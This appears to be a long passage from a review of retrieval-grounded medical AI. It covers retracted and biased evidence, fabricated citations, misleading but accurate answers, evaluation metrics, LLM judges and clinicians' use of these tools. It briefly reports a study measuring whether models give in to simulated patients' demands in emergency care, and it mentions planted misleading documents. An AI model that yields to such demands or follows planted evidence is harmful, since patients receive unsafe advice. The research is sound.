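An accurately cited claim can still be false because the paper is wrong. Journals retract papers after discovering serious errors or misconduct, but copies remain in many collections. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. More than 80% of the models' answers were wrong, stating that the paper had not been retracted. The models wrongly identified at most 55 of 34,070 sound papers as retracted.

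Some chatbots also base answers on retracted work. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked one question about each of 93 retracted stem cell articles. ChatGPT-4o drew on retracted articles in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. DeepSeek's count may be low only because it rarely identified the article behind the question.

Software can guard against retracted papers by looking up each paper's status in PubMed, which labels retractions, instead of asking the model. It can then exclude retracted papers from the corpus, but it has to repeat the check regularly because a journal may retract a paper years after the system has stored it.

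Superseded guidelines are harder to catch because nobody retracts them. The corpus for Zhang and colleagues' quotation test contains a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease, a 2025 guideline on high blood pressure and a 2026 guideline on cholesterol. The 2019 guideline also gives advice on blood pressure and cholesterol. If that advice differs from that in the newer guidelines, an exact quote of it would still pass every check in the test.

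Lewis and colleagues' experiment with world leaders showed that an outdated corpus can sharply lower accuracy. A medical system can reduce the risk by keeping only the current version of each guideline and putting every document's date in the prompt.

### Sound studies that give a biased picture

Publication bias can mislead even when every published study is honest. Suppose 20 studies test whether a fall in RMSSD predicts infection, and half find a link. If journals publish nine of the positive studies and three of the negative ones, a perfect search finds only those 12. An accurate summary would then report that most studies support the link.

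With four times as many studies and the same bias, the count would be 36 to 12, and a program that treats the papers as a fair sample would be more confident in the wrong conclusion. *When More Evidence Hurts* (2026) presents a theorem that, in automated searches on medical treatments, more evidence pushes a program that ignores publication bias towards the verdict "beneficial". In its data, medical terms that matched a standard vocabulary heading had about twice as much evidence as the others, so the risk is greatest for the best-studied treatments. Its remedy is a rule for when to stop collecting evidence.

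Vector search can also add bias. Sahoo et al. (2025) describe how it ranks passages that agree with a claim too high and misses ones that refute it. For example, if one study reports that a biomarker is correlated with a disease and another finds no association after adjusting for other factors, a standard system tends to favor the first. Searching for contrary evidence helps, but it cannot find unpublished studies. For drug trials, software can compare published results with public registries, where researchers list trials before they start. Most wristband studies are not trials and may not be registered.

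Small biomarker studies can also mislead by exaggerating differences. Suppose ill and healthy people truly differ by 0.2 standard deviations in some measure, and many teams each compare 20 ill people with 20 healthy ones. A difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so every team that reports a significant result will exaggerate the true difference at least threefold. Larger studies will find a much smaller difference, or none they can distinguish from chance. A system can guard against this by requiring that a result hold in a second, independent group of people before it describes a biomarker as established.

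Research also covers some groups of people much better than others. Most wristbands measure the pulse with green light, which darker skin absorbs more strongly, so a device tested mainly on people with light skin may be less accurate for others. The paper's conclusion may not mention this, because the researchers had no comparison to report. The system should state who took part in a study and abstain if the patient's group is missing and the difference could matter.

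Abstracts also distort findings, because authors have about 250 words and tend to lead with their most striking result. An abstract might report that RMSSD "fell significantly before infection" when the full paper shows an average fall of 2 ms and no change in many participants. Systems that read only abstracts, as META-RAG mostly does, miss these details. The safeguard is to use the full text, or at least to omit any effect whose size the abstract doesn't give.

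### False papers and false references

Some papers cite studies that don't exist. *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, describes software that checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. That is about one paper in 880, so a doctor is unlikely to come across one by chance. But the rate was 57% higher in review articles, which retrieval systems often rank highly. Publishers had not responded for 98.4% of the affected papers.

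Ordinary mistakes are far more common. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes the same researchers' estimate that about one in four references in medical journals contains an error, though many are probably minor.

Sorting by study design doesn't catch a false systematic review, because it is still labeled a systematic review. The journal notice *Retraction* (2026) concerns a review of small language models in health care by Khalpey, King and Abraham. The review listed 35 included studies, but the journal could not match 25 of them to any identifiable publication, and the tables marked these entries "[Placeholder]". The authors confirmed the facts but wanted to correct the article instead of having it retracted. Before the retraction, a ranking based on publication type could have put the review near the top.

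Software can catch such cases by checking a review's references against PubMed, and a list of approved journals can keep out some false papers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) examines another risk, that someone could plant misleading documents for a system to find. The basic defence is to search only sources that people have vetted.

### Accurate sentences that add up to the wrong message

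An answer can mislead even when all its sources are sound and all its sentences are true. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They describe systems that take facts out of context, leave out what the reader most needs, and accept whatever the question assumes.

The researchers put 178 queries to Google's AI Overviews and the AI search engine Perplexity. The queries included questions about 13 diagnoses that most doctors dispute, such as "adrenal fatigue" and "wind turbine syndrome", and about 28 medical procedures. GPT-4o classified the answers, and the researchers checked a sample.

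| What the answer mentioned | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| That the diagnosis is disputed, when the query was only its name | 100% | 100% |
| That the diagnosis is disputed, when the query asked for its symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| Any statistics, when the query asked for a procedure's complications | 4% | 5% |
| The procedure's benefits, when the query asked for its complications | 6% | 10% |

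The systems evidently had access to information that the diagnoses were disputed, because they included it when someone searched for the name alone. Asking for symptoms implies that the disease exists, and the systems often answered as if it did.

The researchers also asked why each procedure was safe and why it was dangerous. Of the pages cited for either question, an average of only 16% appeared in both answers for Google and 31% for Perplexity. When both answers used the same page, they included different facts from it. For example, the "dangerous" answer used a British health service page on kidney transplants for the risks of blood clots and nerve damage, while the "safe" answer used it for the very low risk of catching cancer from the donated kidney.

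Answers also left out context from their sources. One answer stated that many patients choose to have both breasts removed for reasons such as avoiding a return of cancer. It omitted the source's point that, except for patients at high genetic risk, the operation does not prevent cancer better than less invasive surgery.

The strongest objection, which Wong and colleagues discuss, is that a system should give people what they ask for. Someone who asks about complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested information can be patronising and make the answer harder to read. Anyone who wants more can also check the sources. Wong and colleagues reply that even people who know a lot about health tend to search for what they already believe, and that experts can use separate tools.

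The objection is somewhat convincing for the figures on benefits, but much less so for the other results. A list of complications without their frequency is a poor answer even to the literal question, and a person who asks for the symptoms of a disputed disease needs to know that it is disputed. The study's main weakness is that it didn't test what patients believed after reading the answers, or whether they would have understood the matter better from an ordinary list of search results.

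The systems have changed since then, but omissions remain common. In the September 2026 test by Agnoli and colleagues, AI Overviews earned 21.6% of the points for completeness, though the criteria were written for somewhat longer answers. Physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 questions, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained one. The overviews did better in emergencies, advising care with the right urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases.

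### A true sentence that misleads the patient's doctor

In a system that interprets measurements, the software writes the question, so it can also introduce the assumption. Suppose a program turns the invented patient's finding into the query "low heart rate variability heart disease mortality". It finds a large, careful cohort study, and the report to his doctor includes this sentence, with a correct reference:

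"Low heart rate variability predicts a higher risk of death."

The study exists, supports the sentence and is sound, and other research agrees with it. The sentence would still mislead the doctor, because it leaves out several facts:

- The people in the study had recently had a heart attack, and the patient has not.
- The researchers measured SDNN over 24 hours with chest electrodes, whereas his wristband measured RMSSD overnight.
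- The study compared people whose variability was low with people whose variability was high. It did not examine what happens when one person's value falls from 41 to 24 ms.
- The sentence gives no absolute risk. A doubling from 1% to 2% and a doubling from 10% to 20% would both fit it.

The doctor might reasonably suspect heart disease and refer the patient for tests. If the patient had just stopped taking a beta-blocker, the visit could end without anyone asking about it. Checking the reference would reveal no error, and an evidence grade could make things worse, since the study deserves a good grade for the question it was designed to answer.

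A fairer version would be:

"His overnight RMSSD was 24 ms, compared with his usual 41 ms, and his resting heart rate also rose. Studies have linked low heart rate variability to a higher risk of death after a heart attack, but they used different recordings and did not follow sudden changes in people like him, so they do not show that his risk has risen. Infection, alcohol, poor sleep or a change of medicine could explain these readings. Has he recently stopped or started any medicine?"

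This takes longer to read, and a busy doctor may prefer the short sentence. If space is limited, the study of heart attack survivors is the part to cut, because the question about medicines is more likely to change what the doctor does.

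## How retrieval-grounded medical systems are evaluated

The short sentence about low heart rate variability and the risk of death would pass most common tests and fail only a test of whether the doctor learned what mattered about this patient. A single score for the finished text can't show which step caused such a fault, so evaluators need to measure the search, the choice of evidence, the writing and the possible harm separately.

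*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a scoping review in a JMIR journal, counted what researchers had tested in 157 health care studies up to May 14, 2026.

| What the researchers tested | Studies |
|---|---|
| The search, separately from the final answer | 47 (30%) |
| Whether the retrieved evidence supported the output | 41 (26%) |
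| The same for single claims, sentences or sources | 22 (14%) |
| Whether cited sources were correct | 12 (8%) |
| How the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 (6%) |
| Safety, as a formal outcome | 45 (29%) |
| Anything in a clinical workflow | 17 (11%) |

In 22 of the 45 safety studies, the main measure was a safety or risk score on a rating form. The 110 studies that didn't test the search separately can't show whether a better answer came from better papers or a better prompt.

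The reviewers suggest adding tests as a system gets closer to patients. A benchmark study would describe the corpus, search method and model, and report search quality, final performance and at least one check of evidence support. Studies with simulated cases would add expert review, conflicting evidence and a safety outcome. A pilot with real users would also measure time, trust and handover to clinicians. Prospective studies would need safety limits set in advance, and a system in routine use would need incident logs and repeated testing. The reviewers present these as considerations, not as a validated checklist. They did not grade the studies, so a poor test of the search counts the same as a good one.

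### Search and ranking

Suppose experts know of eight papers relevant to the invented patient's finding. The system retrieves ten papers, including four of those eight.

- precision at 10 = relevant papers retrieved / papers retrieved = 4 / 10 = 0.40
- recall at 10 = relevant papers retrieved / all relevant papers = 4 / 8 = 0.50

Low precision means the model receives many irrelevant passages, and low recall means some relevant evidence is missing. Both measures count every relevant paper equally, so a search that finds four small studies but misses the large one that contradicts them gets the same score as a search that finds the large one and three of the small ones. Measured recall is also too high if the experts' list of relevant papers is incomplete.

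Neither measure depends on the order of the results. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does. An expert grades each paper, and the formula divides each grade by a number that grows with the paper's position *i* in the list:

DCG = Σ gradeᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1)

nDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible order

An expert might grade the three studies from the ranking example by giving the cohort of office workers a 3, the small wristband study a 2 and the review of young athletes a 1. If the system returns them from lowest grade to highest, DCG is 1 + 2/1.585 + 3/2 = 3.76. The best order gives 4.76, so nDCG is 0.79. This is the lowest possible score for these three papers, and a random order would average about 0.9, so an nDCG is hard to interpret without the score of a random order for comparison. The grades also depend on whether the expert gives more weight to sound methods or to similar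 patients.

In the scoping review, 47 studies tested the search. Of these, 32 reported recall, 23 reported precision and only six reported nDCG, which scores the order of results. Adding quality ranking mainly changes the order of papers, which most of these tests would not detect.

### Evidence selection and the sleep-guidance study

A model can receive the right papers and use the wrong ones. To measure this, researchers compare the evidence behind an answer with a reference set, using the F1 score:

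F1 = 2 × correct choices / (items chosen + items in the reference set)

A model that uses five papers, two of which are in the three-paper reference set, scores 2 × 2 / (5 + 3) = 0.50.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, applied this measure to Fitbit records from 1,500 adults. Their corpus is 22 short evidence cards drawn from 46 sources. Each card states when it applies and which claims it cannot support. For example, the card recommending at least seven hours of sleep does not apply to a single short night.

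Agents running on GPT-5.6-Sol, not clinicians, chose the correct cards for each person and wrote guidance from them. Another agent then worked out which cards the guidance needed, without seeing the original selection. The researchers kept a case only if the two sets matched exactly.

A small language model trained on the whole sequence, from sleep pattern to cards to guidance, had an F1 of 0.68 on 300 new people, compared with 0.54 for the same model trained only on the finished guidance. Giving the guidance-only model all 22 cards raised its F1 to just 0.56, so access to the evidence alone was not enough to close the gap. About half of the gain from 0.54 to 0.68 came from having the model draft 16 descriptions of the sleep pattern and using software to pick the best. Without this step, the F1 was 0.61.

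The score partly measures agreement with the labelling procedure. GPT-5.6-Sol itself scored only 0.29 when it wrote guidance in one pass, even though it had all the cards. It cited an average of 4.7 cards per person, while the reference sets averaged 2.0. At those averages, it could not have scored much above 0.60 even if it had cited every reference card. Some of its extra cards may have been reasonable.

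Other choices were clearly wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found that a 69-year-old woman's sleep was short and relied on real evidence, but it advised her to allow more time for sleep. Her record showed that she already spent about 70 minutes more in bed than asleep, and most of that was time awake after she first fell asleep, so the advice addressed the wrong problem.

### Checking faithfulness claim by claim

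A long answer can be mostly right and contain one dangerous error. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, therefore check each claim separately. A language model splits the answer into short claims of the form "ibuprofen, may cause, stomach bleeding". Another model compares every claim with the retrieved passages and labels it supported, contradicted or neutral, which means that the passages don't settle it. Then

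faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

hallucination rate = contradicted claims / all claims

If a report on the invented patient makes five claims, of which the passages support three, contradict one and don't mention one, its faithfulness is 0.6. Its hallucination rate is 0.2 if only the contradicted claim counts as a hallucination, and 0.4 if the unmentioned one does too. Researchers differ on which definition they use, so rates from different studies are often not comparable. Both measures also give every claim the same weight, whether it concerns his average pulse or a drug he should not stop suddenly.

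The checker also makes mistakes. Ji and colleagues trained small models to reproduce GPT-4.1's labels, and the combined checker matched 87.4% of them. Its F1 score was only 0.41 for contradicted claims, the most important kind.

In one of their examples, the passages seem to support the false claim "aspirin is safe for children with viral infections" because they don't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction. The text checker gives the claim a probability of 0.93. MedRAGChecker therefore also looks up the claim in a knowledge graph of medical facts, which gives it 0.05. When the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score below 0.3, the software combines them:

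logit(*P*) = β × logit(text score) + (1 − β) × logit(graph score)

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The combined probability in the example is 0.18, which implies a β of about 0.26, so the graph counts for roughly three times as much as the text. Equal weights would give 0.46.

This catches a dangerous claim, but the result no longer measures faithfulness alone, because it combines whether the passages support a claim with whether the claim is true. It also depends on the graph. For answers from the same model, Meditron3-8B, the measured hallucination rate was 14.6% with the text check alone, 27.3% with a graph that covered 63% of the needed pairs of terms, and 13.5% with a graph that covered 94% and was used only when the two scores clearly conflicted.

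Ji and colleagues report that the combined check agreed with people on 69.8% of "decision-flip" claims, against 63.4% for the text-only check. They define these as claims on which the two checks give opposite verdicts. Only one check can be right on each such claim, so the two percentages should total at most 100. Because they total 133, the comparison probably included other claims, and the size of the improvement is unclear.

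### Citations, correctness and completeness

Citation support is the share of cited statements that their sources support. If a report has six cited statements and four are supported, it scores 0.67. A system could raise this score by citing less, because statements without a reference are not counted. Evaluators should therefore also report the share of factual statements that have a reference.

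Correctness is the share of answers that match an agreed answer, such as 70 of 100 exam questions. An interpretation of a wristband reading often has no agreed answer, so some researchers measure how closely the model's wording matches a doctor's. ROUGE-1, the F1 score for shared words, can be high even when the meaning is reversed. If the doctor wrote "Do not stop taking the beta-blocker suddenly" and the model leaves out "not", six words match, and the score is 2 × 6 / (6 + 7) = 0.92.

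Automatic measures of wording and human raters can also favor different systems. Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues (2025), in *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, tested models on questions from cancer patients, using real doctors' replies as the reference. GPT-4o scored higher on the automatic measures, but human raters slightly preferred GPT-5.

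Completeness is the share of essential facts that the answer contains. For the invented patient, the list might include both changes from his baseline, the lack of any emergency, the possible causes and the question about his medicines. A report that covers three of these five items scores 0.6. The score depends on who wrote the list, and it favors long answers. Omitting the question about his medicines also lowers the score no more than omitting any other item.

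### Abstention and the cost of a wrong answer

*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) defines three measures for systems that can decline to answer. Suppose a system gets 100 questions, and neither its memory nor the retrieved text can correctly answer 20 of them. The system declines 12 of those 20 and three of the others. It answers the remaining eight unanswerable questions incorrectly and the other 77 questions correctly.

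- coverage = questions answered / all questions = 85 / 100 = 0.85
- risk = wrong answers / questions answered = 8 / 85 = 0.09
- abstention F1 = 2 × 12 / (15 + 20) = 0.69

Ordinary accuracy gives a wrong answer and an honest refusal the same score, zero, so guessing always pays. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested a scoring rule that removes this incentive:

*Q* = share correct − *k* × share wrong

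A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and a refusal scores 0. If a system has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 4, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only when the system is more than 80% likely to be right.

In one evaluation, three commercial systems were given the same corpus and 1,000 general-knowledge questions, three times. The corpus turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions. Any answer to these counted as wrong, even if it was true, because the system had not taken it from the corpus.

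| System | Correct | Unanswerable questions answered | *Q*, *k* = 1 | *Q*, *k* = 4 | *Q*, *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 98.1% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 22.2% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 16.7% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

Gemini ranked first on ordinary accuracy, second with a penalty of 1 or 4, and last with a penalty of 9. This is partly due to the strict rule for the 18 questions, which changed 33 of Gemini's 3,000 answers from right to wrong. With the rule, 0.957 of its answers were right and 0.041 were wrong, so with a penalty of 4, *Q* = 0.957 − 4 × 0.041 = 0.793. Without the rule, Gemini would have ranked second with a penalty of 9, scoring about 0.70 against 0.67 for the next system.

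Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, although their system did not come first on *Q*. Also, only the other two systems were explicitly told to decline when the documents lacked the answer. The gap between Gemini and the other two on unanswerable questions is too large to be chance, but the smaller differences are less certain.

The method transfers easily to a medical corpus. A team can remove all papers on beta-blocker withdrawal, ask about the invented patient and check whether the system reports that it has no evidence. However, the scoring should also penalize refusals when the patient needs urgent care, because a score of 0 would let a system decline to interpret a potassium of 6.6 mmol/L without losing points.

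Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt may not change a model's behavior. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 models answered 1,273 medical exam questions under five penalty conditions and never declined to answer. On graduate-level science questions, the same kind of prompt raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 4.9% to 20.8%.

### Harm

The simplest measure of harm is the share of answers in which clinicians find a dangerous statement or omission. Researchers can also weight errors by severity and add them up, but then one fatal error can have the same total as several minor ones, so it is better to report severe errors separately.

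Small tests provide little information about rare harm. If a test finds no harmful answer among *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 90 cases, this is 3.3%, or one patient in 30. Average ratings make rare harm even harder to detect. If 89 texts score 5 for safety and one scores 1, the average is 4.96.

### How far automatic judges agree with clinicians

Because clinicians' time is expensive, researchers often have a second language model grade the answers. In the scoping review, 41 studies did so, and 15 of these took steps to reduce bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 such studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*. Many of the studies that compared the model's grades with experts' grades found moderate to strong agreement, though it varied widely between tasks. Known biases include favoring the first answer in a pair, longer text and the output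 of related models. Evaluators can reduce these biases by shuffling the order of the answers, hiding which model wrote each one and controlling length.

Judges do best on narrow questions. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), they decided whether a model had given in to a simulated patient's demands in emergency care. Over 95 conversations, their agreement with each of two physicians (κ = 0.94 and 0.96) was as high as the physicians' agreement with each other. Agreement was lower (κ = 0.77 and 0.87) on whether the model had refused appropriately, and the judges approved of more refusals than either physician did.

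Agreement can vary just as much within one test. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined answers to people showing signs of psychosis, and κ ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion. In *MeditronFO* (2026), judges compared pairs of answers on which all the clinicians agreed, which should be the easy cases, but matched the clinicians' verdict only 66–77% of the time (κ of 0.45 to 0.58).

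Model judges tend to err by being too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared model judges with clinicians on 50 answers. Against the stricter clinician, GPT-5.5 had a κ of 0.26 and wrongly approved 17 answers. Requiring four judges to agree cut this to eight or nine and raised κ to 0.56, about the same as the best single judge (0.55). The two independent clinicians had a κ of only 0.47 with each other, so no judge could have matched both closely.

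These results support the advice in *AI Consilium* (2026) to test a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. A judge that counts missing facts well may still be poor at recognizing unsafe advice. In the sleep study, the judge, Claude Opus 5, gave the small model 4.08 out of 5 and a larger guidance-only model 3.97. This 0.11 difference is weak evidence that the small model is better unless clinicians also rate it higher.

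### Asking clinicians about validity and action separately

A clinician may believe a finding and still have no use for it. Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, built a system that looks for links between health and data from wearables, phones and blood tests. Twelve physicians and physicians in training reviewed 16 of its candidates and one control, a total of 204 reviews. They rated seven qualities from 1 to 5, four of which were:

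| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Is the association genuine? | 3.69 |
| Is it practical to measure? | 3.28 |
| Does it add to existing markers? | 2.37 |
| Would you act on it for one patient? | 2.34 |

A single quality rating would have hidden the difference of more than a point between belief and action. The control, a ratio of two blood fats that doctors already know to be linked to metabolic risk, tested whether the clinicians separated belief from action. As the researchers had expected, the clinicians rated it 4.83 for validity and 1.50 for added value.

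The written comments also revealed a problem that statistics alone would not show. Eleven clinicians rated the link between irregular sleep and depression scores as valid, but the twelfth gave it the lowest mark because the depression questionnaire itself asks about sleep.

Clinicians who rate the texts also need to see the patient's data. In the sleep study, five medical students rated 90 texts without the sleep records, so they could not have noticed a wrong number. They gave the texts an average of 4.99 for safety. In a later comparison on 30 people, raters checked the statements against the records. GPT Health, a commercial system, averaged 4.65 on the original questions but only 4.08 for data accuracy, while the small model scored 4.98.

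### Testing the chain from signal to interpretation

A five-step chain succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵) if each step succeeds 90% of the time, errors are independent, and no later step corrects an earlier error. A team can find the weakest step by testing each one with an input known to be correct.

| Step | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Signal finding | Add a known change, such as 12 beats per minute, to some recordings | Share of changes found, and false alarms |
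| Query | Reverse the finding from low RMSSD to high | Whether the retrieved papers change |
| Search | Use findings for which experts have listed the relevant papers | Recall at *k* |
| Ranking | Mix the relevant papers with weak and unsuitable ones | nDCG, compared with a random order |
| Writing | Supply the right passages by hand | Faithfulness, correctness and completeness |
| Whole chain | Add "stopped a beta-blocker last week" to the record | Whether the explanation changes |

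Reversing the finding would immediately expose a system such as the gait system, which sends the same queries for every patient.

The team can then replace one step at a time with a perfect version and score the final text again. If hand-picked passages raise the share of correct interpretations from 60% to 80%, while perfect signal finding raises it only to 63%, search and ranking need work first. The separate gains may not sum to the gain from fixing every step, because some patients' reports fail at two steps and improve only when both are fixed.

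Sorting failures by cause also helps. Do Rosario and colleagues checked whether the retrieved text contained the correct answer each time a system failed. In their pilot runs, it did in a third of their own system's failures, so better search would not have fixed those. In the main test, nearly all the wrong answers from the two systems they could check came with retrieved sources.

### Comparing four versions on the same patients

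No published study seems to have isolated the contributions of retrieval, quality ranking and a threshold penalty in interpreting patients' signals. A trial could do this by producing four reports for each patient, with the same model, signal finding and instructions:

- no retrieval
- plain retrieval, in order of relevance
- retrieval ranked by study quality and fit to the patient
- the same ranking with a penalty for studies that rest on one unvalidated cut-off

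Comparing each version with the one before it shows what a single change contributes, except in the first pair, where adding retrieval also makes the prompt longer and the report more authoritative. A fifth version, with passages retrieved for a different patient, would show how much of the gain comes merely from having references.

The patients should include people whose finding has a cause the researchers have confirmed, such as an infection with a positive test or a recorded change of medicine. About a third should have a finding that is only noise. Some of these could have a reading that crossed the limit by chance, followed by a week of normal values and no reported illness. Others could have a sensor fault, such as missed heartbeats that raise RMSSD.

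A good report on a noise case would suggest repeating the measurement and would not name a disease. If a version of the system writes equally confident reports for real and noise findings, the evidence it cites isn't helping the reader tell them apart. Forty noise cases would give only a rough estimate of how often a version overinterprets noise. If it overinterpreted ten of them, its true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 40%.

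Clinicians would rate the reports without knowing the version or which cases were noise. References would reveal the version without retrieval, so clinicians could first rate the text without references and then rate it again with them. They should see the patient's data and answer separate questions:

- Is the main interpretation right?
- Would you act on it, and how?
- Does it contain or omit anything that could cause harm?

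A clinician who has read one report on a patient will read the next one differently. With 120 patients, four versions of each patient's report and two ratings of each version, there are 960 ratings. Twelve clinicians could do 80 each without anyone seeing the same patient twice.

The number of patients needed depends on the size of the effect. For two versions tested on the same patients, an approximate formula is

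patients = 7.84 × (*c* − *d*²) / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in the share of correct reports and *c* is the share of patients for whom one version is right and the other wrong. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% limit. If retrieval corrects 25% of reports and spoils 10%, *d* is 0.15, *c* is 0.35, and the trial needs about 115 patients. If the threshold penalty corrects 15% and spoils 10%, it needs about 780. A correction for making three comparisons would raise both numbers.

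A trial of 120 patients could therefore test retrieval but probably not the penalty. Researchers can save some work by first checking how often the penalty changes the ten passages. If a patient's passages stay the same, the versions with and without the penalty can share one report, so clinicians need to rate only the reports for patients whose passages changed.

### Many ratings from few patients

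Asking more clinicians about the same patients does not solve the sample size problem because, as in the gait study, such ratings are not independent. A standard formula estimates how many independent ratings they are worth:

effective ratings = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *N* is the total number of ratings, *m* is the number per patient, and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same patient. With ρ = 0.5, 240 ratings give the following effective sample sizes.

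| Patients | Ratings per patient | Effective ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 37 |
| 60 | 4 | 96 |
| 120 | 2 | 160 |

With 20 patients, even an unlimited number of clinicians could provide at most 20 / 0.5 = 40 effective ratings. Giving every patient all four versions helps because case difficulty then affects each version alike. The amount each patient's report benefits still varies, and only more patients can average that out.

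In the wearable-biomarker study, individual clinicians agreed only moderately, with Krippendorff's α (another measure of agreement beyond chance) between 0.34 and 0.53. The average of all 12 clinicians' ratings was much more reliable, at 0.87 to 0.95, because averaging raises reliability. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.4, the mean of 12 has a reliability of 12 × 0.4 / (1 + 11 × 0.4) = 0.89. But the high figure describes only how consistently these 12 clinicians ranked 17 candidates, and other clinicians or candidates might not produce the same averages.

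Raters can also show high agreement without agreeing on which texts are better. The 90 sleep texts received 4,320 ratings, and agreement was 0.92 by Gwet's AC2 but only 0.24 by Krippendorff's α. Almost all the ratings were 4 or 5, so the raters agreed that the texts were good but hardly at all on which were better. Requiring raters to rank the reports would probably work better for distinguishing four versions of a system.

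Some studies do not account for repeated measurements. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) supports its automatic judge with 30 paired assessments but does not adjust for repeated cases and clinicians, so the agreement figures could be much less certain than they look. Its test of unanswerable questions had 54 trials per system, but these were 18 questions asked three times each. The difference between the two best systems came from one question.

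One solution is to resample whole patients. Software draws patients at random, with repeats, until it has as many as the study did, then recalculates the result from all their ratings. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* resamples prompts instead of patients. For its best single judge, the interval for κ ran from 0.30 to 0.77, or from weak to strong agreement.

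## Use by clinicians and the rules that apply

Clinicians already use literature-searching language models on a large scale, but researchers have tested few of these systems in clinical workflows. Nearly all the evidence on use concerns tools that answer doctors' typed questions, so it applies only indirectly to systems that start from a patient's signal.

### Who uses these tools, and for what

On October 15, 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published the largest study of use by clinicians, by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues. It covered OpenEvidence, the company behind EvidenceGrade, from January 2024 to June 2026. In that time 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent it about 271 million questions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). That is about 285 each. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

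Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of physicians' questions to AI concerned clinical decisions. A third of the questions were about treatment, and only 13.9% were about diagnosis. Iamedicale's *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article for doctors, notes that most published evaluations test diagnosis and exam questions, so the most common use is one of the least tested.

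Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. According to Nonalgorithmic, such questions made up 35% of the total in the specialty with the lowest share and 88% in emergency medicine. The emergency figure may be partly due to how the researchers sorted questions. Emergency doctors routinely treat heart attacks, for example, but a question about one could count as cardiology. Even so, a doctor who asks about an unfamiliar field is less likely to notice a wrong answer. Relative to their numbers, physicians within ten years of graduation used the tool most.

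The researchers did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Three of them work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), nearly 40% of 1,692 physicians reported using AI to summarize research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024.

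### A hospital system in Belgium

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a university hospital in Brussels built into its electronic health record software. The assistant searches patient data, internal and regional clinical documents, and medical literature. The hospital ran the language model, Qwen3-235B, on its own computers to protect patients' privacy.

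In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with the tool, and 64% of them used it daily. The hospital then opened it to all staff, and 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations in five months. Monthly conversations per person fell from about 17 in the pilot to about three afterwards. A drop was to be expected, since pilot volunteers tend to be enthusiasts and some later users may have joined partway through. More than half of the clinicians still used it at least weekly.

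Summarizing, finding information and drafting notes made up over 70% of conversations in the pilot, and staff continued to use the assistant mainly for such tasks. They sent less feedback after the pilot. Yuksel concludes that hospitals need automatic monitoring as well as feedback, because people stop reporting problems once a tool becomes routine. The figures show that staff found the assistant worth using, but they don't measure how often it was right.

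### General models against specialised tools

Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health challenged the value of specialised tools in a comparison that *Nature Medicine* published on June 12, 2026. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answers from a medical reference work that many hospitals use, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. There were three sets of questions, according to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*:

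- 500 multiple-choice questions on medical knowledge
- 500 health conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench
- 100 questions that NYU physicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT

The general models did better on all three. On the physicians' questions, OpenEvidence only tied with Google's AI-generated search results, which the researchers added as an extra comparison.

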